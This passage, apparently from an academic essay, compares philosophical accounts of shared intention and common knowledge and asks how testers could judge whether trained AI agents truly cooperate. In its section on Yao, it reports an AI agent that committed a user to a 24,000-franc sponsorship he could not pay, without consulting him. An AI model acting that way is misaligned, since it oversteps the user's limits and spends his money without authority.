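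Suspicion also prevents a joint commitment. If Ben doubts that Ann really wants p, they have no mutual belief that both want it, so they are not jointly committed, even if Ann thinks they are. Levesque and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives no criteria for detecting deception or recognising true commitment, so an assessor who uses their definition still needs a way to tell whether agents meet it.

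### Comparison with Bratman's account

Like Bratman, Cohen and Levesque explain acting together through the attitudes of individuals, but they differ from him on what can end a commitment. For Bratman, Ann's intention normally lasts only if Ben's does. Under a joint persistent goal, Ben's loss of interest doesn't by itself release Ann. If it makes p impossible, both are released once they mutually believe that p is impossible. Ann and Ben can also use q to make each one's commitment depend on the other's. Smith and Cohen do this for a team that forms when one agent makes a request and another confirms it. The resulting commitment is relative to the requester's own, so it ends if both come to believe that the requester has withdrawn the request.

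The duty to inform is part of the definition of a joint persistent goal, but not of Bratman's conditions. If Ann's flight is cancelled and she still intends that they travel to Boston, means-end coherence gives her a reason to tell Ben, since they need a new plan. She no longer has that reason if she gives up the trip altogether.

The two accounts are closer on helping. Partners with a joint intention want the whole action done, so neither will deliberately make the other's part impossible. If Ann has done her part and sees Ben struggling with his, she will want to redo hers when the whole action requires it. Bratman reaches a similar result from means-end coherence.

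The largest difference from Bratman's account is that a joint persistent goal specifies what the members want to achieve but not how. Ann and Ben could be jointly committed to getting to Boston while she buys train tickets for them both and he hires a car. Tambe reports a warning from the computer scientist Nicholas Jennings that team members could pursue solutions that cancel each other out. Bratman guards against this by requiring that the members' sub-plans mesh.

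A joint persistent goal also doesn't require each person to want p to come about through the other's intention. The two arm-twisters in Bratman's example could mutually believe that both want the walk to happen, and each could be committed to telling the other if it became impossible. They would then seem to have a joint persistent goal without satisfying Bratman's conditions.

### SharedPlans

Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, keep the emphasis on mutual belief but add the plans. In their example, Kate and Dan agree to make dinner. Kate will make the appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make dessert together. They have a *SharedPlan* if they meet three requirements:

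- They mutually believe that they have a recipe for the whole activity, which here means a set of steps for making dinner.
- Each intends that dinner be made and that the other succeed in their part.
- Each step has an individual plan or a further SharedPlan behind it.

Kate doesn't need to know how Dan makes lasagna, but she must believe that he has a way of making it. They also can't both plan to use the same pan at the same time. Both need to know the details for the dessert. Kate and Dan can begin with a *partial* SharedPlan, in which some steps are missing or nobody has yet decided who will do what.

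Like Bratman, Grosz and Kraus distinguish intending *to* from intending *that*. In their theory, someone who intends that dinner be made will consider anything they could do to help bring it about, and will not hold intentions that they believe conflict. Grosz and Kraus use these principles to derive meshing sub-plans, mutual support and much of the responsiveness that Bratman described in 1992. They leave out the continual monitoring of a partner's actions.

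SharedPlans are more flexible about communication than joint persistent goals. If Kate can't finish the appetizer but still intends that they make dinner, she will consider telling Dan, since this may help save the meal. If she gives up on dinner, the SharedPlan ends and she has no obligation under it to tell him, though she may do so for another reason, such as wanting to cook with him again. Grosz and Kraus contrast this flexibility with the "strong and rigid communication requirement" of Levesque and colleagues.

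The flexible approach can also explain why agents tell each other more than whether a goal is finished. In Tambe's simulation, helicopters waiting for their scouts need to know the enemy's position as well as when the scouting is over. A joint persistent goal leads the scouts to report that they have finished. Scouts with a SharedPlan could also work out that the others need the enemy's position, though this takes more reasoning.

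An agent that leaves without a word could therefore have had a SharedPlan until that moment. Under the 1990 definition, it never had a joint persistent goal, because its weak goal did not last until there was mutual belief. Taken literally, then, the definition doesn't allow anyone to break a joint commitment. Observers who see a silent exit can rule out a joint persistent goal, but they can't establish one from good behaviour so far, because the definition also depends on what the agent does later.

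### Broken commitments

*A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (Cignarale and Rincon Galeana, 2026) allows for violations of commitments, which it represents as diagrams. Each point stands for one agent's commitment, a line between two points for a joint commitment between two agents, and a filled triangle for one among three. When agents restate their commitments, the logic updates the diagram and drops any they don't restate.

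In Cignarale and Rincon Galeana's example, Alex has invited Baldo and Carla to a party. Alex and Carla are committed to going, and Baldo has said that he will let them know. The first diagram has one triangle in which Baldo comes and another in which he doesn't. In one version, the friends then argue, and Baldo decides not to go but doesn't tell the others. His point in the diagram is now on its own and represents only an individual commitment to stay away. In another version, he stops replying to the group chat, and the new diagram has no point for him. Cignarale and Rincon Galeana treat both as violations of his earlier joint commitment. Either way, Alex and Carla remain jointly committed to each other. Levesque and colleagues did not consider this possibility because they limited their definitions to two agents.

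The updated diagram shows which commitments remain, but it doesn't give Baldo a continuing duty to tell the others that he has dropped out. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a study of promises that language-model agents make to users, instead treats a commitment as something a debtor owes a creditor. Once some condition holds, the debtor must perform an action within a certain time, unless released. On this view, an agent can break a commitment even if it never had the corresponding goal.

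## Whether the conditions pick out cooperation among people

Bratman's conditions can help assess trained agents only if they correctly identify cooperation among people. Some critics say the conditions count people who are merely using each other as cooperating. Others say the conditions exclude young children or ignore what partners owe one another.

Bratman doesn't count every activity that comes from a shared intention as cooperation. He allows that two people may share an intention even if one threatened the other into agreeing, and he reserves the word "cooperative" for activities free of coercion. *Joint Action Lecture 08*, from a course by the philosopher Stephen Butterfill, quotes him admitting that this involves "a bit of linguistic legislation".

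### Partners who use each other

Chess players and boxers act together on purpose while trying to beat each other, so cooperation must require more than acting together on purpose. Blomberg (2021), in *Intentional cooperation and acting as part of a single body*, argues that cooperation at least excludes *brute coercion*. Someone uses brute coercion when they physically make another person do something and either mean to bypass that person's own plans or don't care whether they bypass them. In one example, a cook drags an unwilling companion to a broken oven door and handcuffs him there to keep it shut. A threat isn't brute coercion, because the victim still decides what to do.

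A single act of brute coercion needn't end a joint activity. If the oven door breaks while two people are cooking dinner, and one shoves the other against it to keep the heat in, they may still be making dinner together. The person shoved may even be glad of it afterwards, but Blomberg doesn't count the episode as cooperative. He thinks Bratman's conditions arguably capture cooperation in this sense, because interlocking intentions and meshing sub-plans rule out bypassing the other person's agency in this way.

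In his lecture notes *A Counterexample to Bratman*, Butterfill argues that people can meet the 1993 conditions without cooperating, even when neither forces the other. In his example, two bitter rivals are handcuffed to the steering wheel of a moving car, which neither is strong enough to steer alone. One wants them both to die and plans to force the other at gunpoint to drive over a cliff. She loses the gun, but then realises that her rival intends the same thing, so she doesn't need it. If they now drive over the cliff, each relying on the other's intention, they seem to meet the conditions. Butterfill once thought this refuted Bratman but is no longer sure. Neither rival is now forcing the other, and it is hard to say how they differ from two people who share a plan to die together.

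In Butterfill's second, more careful case, Ayesha and Ahmed are at a table that each can tilt along only one axis. Ayesha intends that they make a ball hit a red square, and Ahmed intends that they make it hit a blue cross. Their plans can both succeed, each intends to succeed partly through the other's intention, and all of this is common knowledge. They therefore meet Bratman's conditions, except that the activities they intend are different. He argues that they still aren't acting together, because each treats the other's intention merely as something to exploit or work around.

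Beatrice and Baldric are in the same position, except that they happen to have the same target. Butterfill argues that this coincidence, which neither of them uses, can't turn two people exploiting each other into partners. But Beatrice and Baldric do meet the 1993 conditions, so the conditions aren't sufficient.

Bratman can reply that he asks for more than this. Gold and Sugden report that he requires each person to take the success of the other's intention as an end of their own, not just as a fact to plan around. But Ayesha could seemingly do this for Ahmed's intention too, if his success helps hers. The persistence interdependence that Bratman added later may not help either, since neither player can control the ball alone, so each has reason to give up if the other does. Blomberg's more direct repair would require each participant to believe or assume that there is a single goal they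 both intend. This excludes Beatrice and Baldric if they ignore their common target, though it adds a condition to Bratman's list.

The philosopher Hans Bernhard Schmid has made the opposite complaint. According to *Joint Action Lecture 03*, he holds that Ann can intend "that we have lunch" only because she and Ben already share an intention to have lunch, so Bratman assumes what he set out to explain. Butterfill rejects this. His own objection and Schmid's can't both be right, because if people can intend that "we" do something while merely exploiting each other, such an intention doesn't presuppose a shared one.

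### Equilibria and team reasoning

Gold and Sugden's complaint starts from game theory. Two players' choices form a *Nash equilibrium* when neither could do better by changing only their own choice. If u₁ and u₂ are the players' payoffs, the choices a\* and b\* are an equilibrium when

u₁(a\*, b\*) ≥ u₁(a, b\*) for every a, and u₂(a\*, b\*) ≥ u₂(a\*, b) for every b.

Gold and Sugden argue that the core of several philosophers' accounts fits every such equilibrium. Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller, for example, say roughly that someone has a "we-intention" if they intend to do their part, believe that the other will do theirs, believe that the other expects this, and so on. Suppose two people fish the same waters. Each gets 3 if both take a moderate catch and 2 if both take a large one. If only one takes a large catch, that person gets 4 and the other gets 1. A large catch is best for each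 whatever the other does, so both take one and the stock collapses. Each intends to do their part and correctly expects the other to do theirs, but they don't jointly intend to ruin the fishery. Tuomela and Miller limit their analysis to "joint social actions", but Gold and Sugden say this restriction assumes the idea that needs explaining.

Gold and Sugden argue against Bratman using the game Hawk-Dove, in which a player can demand the whole resource (hawk) or back down (dove). Suppose the first player intends the outcome "I play hawk, you play dove", expects it to come about partly because the second player intends it, and knows that the second reasons the same way. The pair then seems to meet Bratman's core conditions. Gold and Sugden accept that his 1992 requirement of some willingness to help would exclude the pair, but they object that he states it informally and relies on readers already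 knowing what cooperation is.

The planning theory gives Bratman a better answer than they allow. Suppose the first player hesitates and is about to play dove. If the second player really intended that the first play hawk, means-end coherence would press the second to help the first do so. But the second player would be delighted by the switch to dove, since backing down against a hawk yields 0, while even playing dove against a dove yields 2. The second player predicts that the first will play hawk and adapts to it but doesn't intend it, and so fails Bratman's first condition.

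This answer works less well in the game Hi-Lo. Two players each choose "high" or "low" without talking. Both get 2 if both choose high, both get 1 if both choose low, and otherwise both get nothing. Even a player who cares only about their own payoff wants the other to choose high and would help them do it.

Gold and Sugden also use Hi-Lo to develop their alternative. Almost everybody chooses high. In an experiment they cite, 54 of 56 students did so in each of two versions of the game. But standard game theory can't explain why they should. Under the theory, each player should make the same choice as the other, so both (high, high) and (low, low) are equilibria, and each player's choice depends on what the other will do.

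Players who use *team reasoning* ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?". In Gold and Sugden's simplest version, a player reasons from four premises:

1. I am a member of this group.
2. It is common knowledge in the group that each member identifies with it, meaning that each thinks of it as a single unit pursuing one objective.
3. It is common knowledge that each member wants the group's payoff to be as large as possible.
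4. It is common knowledge that one combination of actions does this best.

The player concludes, "I should do my part in that combination." In Hi-Lo this means choosing high. In the fishing game, it means taking a moderate catch if the group's payoff is highest when both players do so, even though a large catch would give the individual a higher payoff.

For Gold and Sugden, an intention is collective if it comes from team reasoning. Two pairs of players can therefore make the same choices, (high, high), and differ in whether they act together. In one pair, each player thinks the other is equally likely to choose either option and calculates that high has an expected payoff of 1 and low only ½. These players' intentions are individual. In the other pair, both players reason as a team, so their intentions are collective.

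Blomberg doubts that thinking of a group as one agent is enough for cooperation. A dictator might settle a state's policy by letting cabinet officials fight to the death. The state would still act as a single agent, and the officials could think of themselves as parts of it while each tried to kill the others. Blomberg argues that the idea works if participants instead act as if they were parts of a single, properly functioning body and were trying to achieve its goal.

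Gold and Sugden conclude that their theory and Bratman's are complementary. A shared intention in Bratman's sense commits people to doing something together, and team reasoning explains how they then choose their parts. This doesn't affect their main point, which is that behaviour at an equilibrium doesn't show what produced it.

That point applies especially to agents trained on a shared reward, because their game resembles Hi-Lo more than Hawk-Dove. When every agent receives the same reward, the policies that earn the most are always a Nash equilibrium, since no agent could raise the common total by changing alone. Worse combinations can also be equilibria, as (low, low) is, and joint training might settle at either. Agents can reach the best equilibrium without team reasoning. Bratman's account doesn't count them as sharing an intention on that evidence, but only because it requires intentions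 that the equilibrium doesn't establish.

### Intentions about intentions

To intend that they travel by way of Ben's intention, Ann must have an intention about an intention. Blomberg objects that this is demanding, since young children who can't yet form such attitudes still take part in what looks like cooperation.

Bratman's reply that the content of these intentions can be tacit accounts for adults who have never put them into words. It accounts for a child only if the child has dispositions that justify attributing that content, such as caring whether a playmate joins in willingly. A child who can't tell a willing partner from one who has been pushed into place has no such tacit intention.

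Bratman no longer claims that his conditions are necessary, so cooperating children don't refute him, but his conditions don't explain how they cooperate. A test for intentions about intentions might fail a pair of cooperating three-year-olds. Blomberg's proposal about acting as parts of one body is less demanding because it doesn't require such intentions, though he leaves open whether it describes what children do.

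### What partners owe each other

Gilbert thinks Bratman leaves out Sue's standing to call Jack back when he draws ahead on their walk. *Shared intention and personal intentions* (Gilbert 2009) sets three requirements for an account of shared intention. The account must allow people to share an intention even if they lack matching personal intentions. It must explain why no one can change or cancel the shared intention without the others' agreement, unless they have some special understanding. It must also explain why each person owes it to the others to act in line with the shared intention, so that they may rebuke anyone who doesn't.

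On her own account, people share an intention when they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body", which means acting together, as far as possible, like a single body with that intention. They create the commitment by openly showing one another that they are ready for it, which doesn't require an explicit agreement. In one of her examples, Isobel tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together, and they exchange pleased glances and start working out the details. The resulting obligations aren't moral, and neither party can cancel the commitment alone.

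Bratman replies with the example of a quartet whose members have all read Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed self-interest. They have made it clear that nobody owes anybody anything and that each will stay only as long as it suits them. They still listen to one another, adjust their playing and intend that they perform the piece together. Bratman concludes that they share an intention without mutual obligation. He grants that obligations usually accompany shared intentions, since partners tend to make promises or encourage one another to rely on them.

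Gilbert could insist that the musicians have only personal intentions that fit together well, or that they have obligations whatever they say, so the example won't persuade someone who already thinks obligation is essential. Experiments haven't settled the matter either. *Three strategies for shared intention* (Butterfill 2025) describes researchers who think their findings show that everyday judgements reflect distinctive features of Gilbert's account. Another researcher disputes their methods, and a study that Butterfill co-wrote has apparently contrasting results.

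Obligation may also fail to guarantee cooperation. Blomberg imagines two hikers, Jane and Hilda, who are jointly committed to climbing a mountain as a body. Jane picks Hilda up and carries her, struggling, towards the top. From a distance they look much like a single hiker, and each may still be acting on her commitment. Blomberg concludes that Gilbert's account needs his stricter notion of a properly functioning body to rule out this case.

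### Acting together without shared intention

Bratman, Gilbert, and Gold and Sugden all look for a special kind of intention. In *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022) try to say what acting together is without mentioning any mental state. They begin with two ways a plural sentence can be true. "The tiny leaves fell from the tree" is true because each leaf fell, while "The tiny leaves blocked the drain" is true even though no single leaf blocked it.

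Goals can be collective in the same way. Several people's actions have a *collective goal* when the actions together, and not just each one separately, are directed to one outcome. Butterfill and Sinigaglia suggest that something must coordinate all the actions in a way that would normally help bring the outcome about. A shared intention could do this, but so could a habit or the scent marks that ants follow.

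In one example, two hunters from villages on opposite sides of a mountain track the same bear. Neither knows about the other, they fire at the same moment, and only the two shots together kill it. In another, two friends hide in a tree and fire together at a bear, and again only the two shots together kill it. The villagers each have the goal of killing the bear, but nothing coordinates their actions towards that goal, so only the friends have a collective goal.

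A test for collective goals may let in too much. Butterfill himself raised this worry in *Joint Action Lecture 08*, using the example of two people who lift a heavy block by pulling on opposite ends of one rope. The rope and pulleys coordinate their efforts, whatever they think of each other. Agents trained together pose the same problem. On a natural reading, the choices of two lever-pullers from one training run have a collective goal, because their training coordinates those choices in a way that normally earns the reward. The test would therefore pass some coordination that researchers on this subject class as coincidental.

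Butterfill and Sinigaglia propose further research on the account instead of asking anyone to accept it as it stands. They want to find out which mechanisms give actions a collective goal, and which make actions cooperative or committed. If the same mechanism does both, cooperation may belong in the definition. If the mechanisms are separate, there may be several ways of acting together. They cite some evidence that the brain's representations of movements can give people's actions a collective goal, but say too little is known to decide the larger question.

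The lecture also offers a way to define cooperation without intentions. In its example, two married economists always choose whatever costs the pair least, even when that means more work for one of them. After their divorce, they still do things together when it is worthwhile, but each considers only their own costs. Butterfill thinks they cooperated more while they were married, and he proposes that actions are cooperative to the extent that each person takes everybody's costs into account.

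In *Shared Agency without Shared Intention*, Asarnow keeps Bratman's appeal to mental states but drops the planning. He imagines a series of increasingly complex creatures to see how much they can do together without Bratman's kind of intention. The first has beliefs and desires but no desires about what others do, and can reach little more than a Nash equilibrium. The second also wants others to act alongside it, which Asarnow calls a "taste for sociality", and this can lead it to help them. The third also has desires about other creatures' minds, so it can want its partner to take part willingly and can want that neither of them frustrate what the other most wants.

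Asarnow argues that two such creatures could walk down Fifth Avenue together. One objection is that desires change easily. The third creature helps its partner only if its desires happen to last and produce a further desire to help, whereas a planner who abandons a partner for no reason is irrational. Asarnow answers that planners are often irrational. He then adds a fourth creature that can decide what to do now and is under rational pressure to act on its strongest desires. It can't plan a party for next week, but Bratman accepts that two people who meet on 65th Street and chat until one turns off at 59th are walking together, and they needn't plan anything either. Asarnow concludes that if these two people act together, so do his creatures.

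The argument is persuasive for short activities. But it doesn't solve the problem about young children, because the third and fourth creatures need desires or decisions about other minds, which may be as hard to form as intentions about intentions. *Cooperation* goes further and denies that cooperation needs shared intentions at all, arguing that people who fill roles in a structured organisation can cooperate without them.

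### One theory or several

In his 2025 paper, Butterfill argues that no single approach will cover every case. He compares three and finds them all coherent. In the first, one intention belongs to two people at once, the way two siblings share one mother. In the second, the people make up a further subject with its own intentions. The third is Bratman's, which uses only the ordinary attitudes of individuals. Butterfill also says nobody has yet published a successful counterexample to Bratman's theory, though his own lectures try to supply one.

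Butterfill argues that each theory could be true of the people who live by it, so theorists need all three theories rather than Bratman's alone. Two people facing a pile of dirty dishes might have read a book that defends the first approach, and so think of themselves as having a single intention to wash up and try to act accordingly. Another pair might have read Bratman and formed the intentions he lists. Over time, each pair's way of thinking could become second nature.

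A critic can answer that people may act as if they had one mind without having one. Butterfill responds that the critic then needs a way to say what a theory of shared intention should explain before choosing a theory, and that the usual examples of walks and duets don't provide one. He counts six features on which theories of Bratman's type disagree, such as whether partners must be disposed to help. If each is a yes-or-no choice, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible theories. He admits that he can't stop there, because this seems to allow almost anything. An assessor's claim that "these agents share an intention" therefore isn't definite until someone specifies which features it includes.

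### What each account would have a tester look for

Suppose a tester watches Ann and Ben carry a table through a house. On Bratman's account, the tester should give Ann an easy way to drag the table along her own route against Ben's wishes, and see whether she takes it or works out a route with him. To check for Butterfill's exploiters, the tester could tell both of them that Ben now wants the table in a different room, even though his next few steps still suit Ann. If she had been relying only on his movements, she would carry on, whereas a partner in a common project would stop to sort out where the table should go.

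To apply Gilbert's account, a tester would check whether Ann rebukes Ben when he puts down his end and wanders off, and whether Ben accepts that she may do so or asks her to release him. If Bratman is right about the quartet, they may have shared an intention even if Ann doesn't rebuke him.

Gold and Sugden would need to know how Ann and Ben reached their decisions. The pair's choices are evidence of this only where "What should I do?" and "What should we do?" have different answers, as in the fishing game, and even there Ann might hold back out of kindness. When the reward is fully shared, the best choice for the team is always consistent with individual reasoning, so the tester would have to change the rewards or find evidence of the reasoning itself.

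Applying Butterfill and Sinigaglia's account means finding what coordinates the two carriers and whether it normally gets tables moved. Butterfill's other proposal allows a simpler test, in which Ann can choose an awkward grip that makes the whole job easier. If she chooses it only when it is also easier for her, she is considering only her own effort.

Asarnow's tester would check whether Ann helps when Ben gets stuck, and whether she prefers a willing partner to one forced to lift. Failing to plan next week's move wouldn't count against her. The view that one intention can belong to two people is the hardest to test. Butterfill reports that researchers don't yet have a method for telling whether people think of themselves that way.

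## What the conditions would mean for a trained policy

Bratman's conditions are all about intentions, so a policy that has no intentions can't meet them, however well it plays with its partner. A tester therefore has to ask whether a trained policy has intentions before asking how they connect with its partner's. With Ann and Ben, the tester can skip the first question, because nobody doubts that they each have intentions.

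### Pursuing a reward and following a plan

On a functional reading, a network state is an intention if it plays the role intentions play in planning, which is to persist, rule out conflicting options and require further steps. Bratman's method encourages this reading, since he explains intentions by their roles and allows that different psychological mechanisms could fill those roles.

Training a network to maximise a reward doesn't by itself give it such a state. In his 2022 lecture, Bratman remarks that "not all goal-directed agents are planning agents", and a simple trained policy may be goal-directed without planning. Suppose the policy has no memory. Its choice of action a then depends only on the current state s, so for any history h that leads to s,

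π(a | s, h) = π(a | s).

A kitchen agent might earn the same reward for onion soup and tomato soup. A planner who has just chosen tomato treats the question as settled and carries on. In a policy without memory, the earlier choice affects later ones only through what it changed in the kitchen. If the agent is now nearer the tomatoes, it will probably continue towards them. But if it is halfway between the two ingredients and picks at random, it may turn round.

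Many policies do have memory, either in a recurrent network, which passes information from one step to the next, or in a language agent's transcript. The argument doesn't rule out intentions in these policies, but it suggests that there would be evidence of one if an earlier choice still steered the agent when its present situation favoured neither option.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea, in *Representation and Agency* (2026), argues that being an agent also takes some unity of purpose. Shea distinguishes accounts of *outcome-directedness*, which are based purely on behaviour, from accounts of *goal-directedness*, which require internal representations. Accounts of outcome-directedness already require some coherence, because a system that kept undoing its own work wouldn't show a pattern of pursuing anything. Accounts of goal-directedness don't require this coherence, since a network could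 represent two goals and pursue each at the other's expense.

Shea gives the example of someone at a buffet who wants both food and the good opinion of friends. If the balance between these aims shifts from moment to moment, the person may achieve neither, however well they calculate each move. Shea concludes that the better a system's mechanisms for keeping its aims in a fairly stable balance, the more of an agent it is. A tester therefore needs to show both that the network represents the joint goal and that this goal influences the agent's behaviour consistently when other goals conflict with it.

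### Intention-like states in language models

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, asks in "Intention-like representations in language models?" whether anything inside a language model plays the role of an intention. In an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, he describes five properties that philosophers associate with intentions:

- *Directive function*: a belief that there is beer in the fridge should match the fridge, while an intention to put beer there should change it.
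- *Distality*: people can intend to click their fingers now or to retire in thirty years.
- *Abstraction*: an intention can leave details open, as an intention to get a well-paid job does.
- *Commitment*: an intention settles on one option and resists reconsideration.
- *Planning*: an intention prompts further intentions about means and excludes incompatible ones.

Williams compares two kinds of internal state with this list. A *function vector* is a pattern of activity that makes a model perform a type of task, such as giving opposites. Eric Todd and colleagues extracted one from a model that had read pairs like "rich, poor". When they inserted it while the model processed the single word "common", the model produced "rare". An *output feature* pushes a model towards a particular output. When Anthropic's model Claude completes a rhyming couplet, a feature for the final word can be active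 before the second line begins, and it influences the words leading up to the rhyme.

He finds some evidence of directive function in both kinds of state, and stronger evidence of distality and abstraction. Output features also meet the planning condition fairly well. The evidence is weakest for commitment. At the end of the couplet's first line, features for several possible rhymes, such as "rabbit" and "habit", are active together and all affect what follows. The model then samples its words from a probability distribution, so it may end the poem differently on another run. An intention would commit the model to one ending, but these features only make some endings more likely.

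This weakness matters for acting together, because Ben can plan around Ann's choice of train only if she has settled on it. But language agents might settle questions outside the network. Once an agent has written "I'll fetch the onions" in its transcript, that sentence is part of the input to every later step. The sentence acts as a commitment only if it keeps the agent from switching to another task without good reason.

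Williams concludes in an abstract on PhilPeople that language models have states that resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ways. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that attempts to match internal features with beliefs, desires or intentions are too fragile, and that researchers should ground interpretability in behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both internal representations and dispositions to act. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also combine the two to study an agent that moves across a grid towards a goal. They note that no established method reliably attributes goals to such systems. The functional reading supports combining internal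 and behavioural evidence, because it defines an intention as a state with a particular influence on behaviour.

### Measuring intention from choices

It is also possible to look for intentions without opening the network. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, calculate an *intention quotient* from a policy's choices. For a given outcome and state s, let P_max(s) and P_min(s) be the highest and lowest probabilities of reaching the outcome under any policy allowed in the comparison. Let P_π(s) be the probability under the policy being assessed. The quotient is

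ρ(s) = [P_π(s) − P_min(s)] / [P_max(s) − P_min(s)].

The quotient is 1 if the policy makes the outcome as likely as any policy could, and 0 if it makes the outcome as unlikely as any policy could. The denominator, called the *scope of agency*, measures how much the agent's choices can affect the outcome. The average over a series of states gives more weight to those where the agent has more influence.

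In their example, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocks the view. They count a quotient of at least 0.75, with an average scope of agency of at least 0.5, as evidence that the car's policy aimed at the collision. The quotient was 0.73, but the scope of agency was only 0.18, so the car's choices had made little difference. They therefore varied the slipperiness of the road, the pedestrian's caution and whether the truck was there. After they added twenty variations, the quotient was 0.84 and the scope of agency 0.50, which counted as evidence of intention. Two other driving policies ended with quotients of 0.53, which was inconclusive, and 0.14, which was evidence against intention.

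Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, stresses that these numbers are only evidence of intention, since an agent acting at random might make the same choices by chance. The quotient also can't distinguish a policy's aims from its side effects. A car built only to arrive early could score high for collisions if driving fast also makes collisions most likely. The collision would then be like the offence that Bratman's awkward party guest expects to give but doesn't intend.

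The thesis also defines commitment, roughly as follows. A policy is committed to an outcome if, from some point on, its quotient stays high whenever the outcome is possible but not yet assured. But the thesis models agents as policies without memory, so an agent can count as committed even though no earlier decision constrains it, and Bratman's notion of stability requires more than that.

For a team, the outcome could be that the two agents serve a soup. The method treats the partner as part of the environment, and Cano Córdoba and colleagues leave shared intentions to future work. Suppose the partner always brings onions at step 20, and the agent always puts out a pot at step 19. If no other policy would do better, the agent's quotient is 1, even though it would still put out the pot if the partner were missing. A high quotient is therefore some evidence that a policy aims at the joint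 outcome, but not that it aims to get there through the partner's intention. A tester could learn more by varying the partner, as Cano Córdoba and colleagues varied the road.

### A "functional illusion" of cooperation

In the paper on legal liability, Yao accepts that AI agents behave as if they met several conditions for shared cooperative activity. They adjust to feedback, break a user's goal into steps and keep track of a task over many exchanges. Yao calls this a "functional illusion", arguing that current systems don't form we-intentions, have no normative commitments and can't take part in genuine common knowledge. People who treat the system as a real partner may trust it too much and check its work too little.

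On the functional reading, a system that did everything intentions and commitments do would be missing nothing, and there would be no illusion. Yao supports the claim that something is missing only by citing a 2004 paper, written long before today's language agents existed.

One of Yao's cases is better evidence. In 2026, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, which he couldn't pay. Yao asks whether the sponsorship was part of a shared plan or something the agent chose without consulting him. The agent pursued the man's goal but didn't treat his budget as a constraint. In Bratman's terms, it failed to seek sub-plans that meshed with his, and a court could find this failure in the log. The case shows where one agent's apparent cooperation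 failed, which is more useful to a tester than a general claim that AI systems can't cooperate.

### Knowledge without an inner representation

Yao's claim about common knowledge conflicts with a standard definition in computer science. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines knowledge for networks of processors. A *run* is one complete possible history of the system. An agent's *local state* is the information it started with and what it has observed since. The agent knows a fact if, in every possible run, the fact holds at every point where the agent has that same local state.

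With knowledge defined this way, an observer can check for common knowledge without going through its endless levels one by one. The observer links any two situations that at least one agent can't tell apart. A fact is common knowledge if no chain of these links leads from the actual situation to one where the fact is false.

Suppose two kitchen agents each receive a signal exactly when the pot is boiling. Neither can confuse a boiling pot with a cold one or be unsure whether the other has the signal. By this definition, they have common knowledge that the pot is boiling, even if nothing in either network represents pots or partners. An observer who knows how the game works can establish this without examining the networks.

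The agents would have this knowledge even if their policies ignored the signal. But for Bratman, openness matters because it helps people plan together, and knowledge that doesn't affect an agent's choices can't help with planning. A tester should therefore check whether an agent's behaviour changes with what the other agent knows.

Halpern and Moses illustrate such a difference with a puzzle about children with muddy foreheads. Alice and Bob are both muddy, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know. He then asks repeatedly whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. At first, neither can. But if Alice were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and known at once that he was muddy. So when he says no, Alice can infer that she is muddy too, and Bob can reason in the same way. If their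 father had told each of them privately, this reasoning would have failed, because Alice couldn't have been sure that Bob had heard.

### Messages that may not arrive

Agents that can't observe the same event may have to rely on messages. In the *coordinated attack problem*, two divisions of an army will win if they attack the enemy together, but either will lose if it attacks alone. Their generals can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends a message proposing an attack at dawn, but doesn't know whether it arrived. If it did, the second general can send a confirmation, but then doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived. Each delivery adds one more level of knowledge, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels.

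No fixed procedure can solve the problem. Suppose one guaranteed a joint attack after n messages had arrived. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, and so must attack either way. The other general must then attack even without that message, or the sender would attack alone. So n − 1 messages would be enough, and repeating the argument reduces the number to zero. But without any messages the generals have no plan to attack. Halpern and Moses prove that agents can't attain common knowledge when communication isn't guaranteed, and that they need common knowledge to perform actions that must be simultaneous.

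If shared intention required strict common knowledge, this result would rule it out for trained agents with an unreliable connection, and for people who arrange a trip by email. Bratman's 2022 version requires only that each participant can learn about the others' intentions from evidence. Halpern and Moses also describe weaker forms of common knowledge that agents can attain, such as knowledge that spreads to everyone within a fixed time. *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* proposes "action-stamped" common belief, which concerns what each agent believes when it acts, even if the agents act at different times, and argues that this is, in a sense, necessary and sufficient for joint behaviour. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) offers another alternative for situations that change over time. If the agents' messages can get lost, a tester should look for one of these weaker states. This problem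 doesn't arise in Hanabi, because every player sees every hint.

### Whether identical training is enough

Halpern and Moses cite two ways people gain common knowledge. People can witness an event together, or they can belong to the same community, as licensed drivers do when they all know what a red light means. For machines, belonging to a community corresponds to information that designers put into them before they join the system.

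Identical training seems to give agents common knowledge of their shared policy, if common knowledge is defined over the set of possible runs. Under that definition, any fact that holds in every run is common knowledge. If the only possible runs are games between two copies of one policy, each agent's partner follows that policy in every run, so it is common knowledge between the copies that they follow the same policy.

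Whether agents have common knowledge depends on which runs the observer counts as possible. Suppose two lever-pullers from one training run both always choose the third lever. If they only ever play each other, it is common knowledge that both will choose it. If either might instead meet a stranger, its local state before the choice is the same in both cases, so it no longer knows what its partner will do, even though its network hasn't changed. If an agent will meet strangers after training, the observer has to include those games too.

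Even if the agents only ever play each other, identical training may not give them the common knowledge Bratman requires. He requires their intentions to be common knowledge, but the lever-pullers have common knowledge only of their choices, which may be mere habits. An agent also can't learn from training what only the other has just seen, such as a pot boiling over.

### Predictions for two kitchen agents

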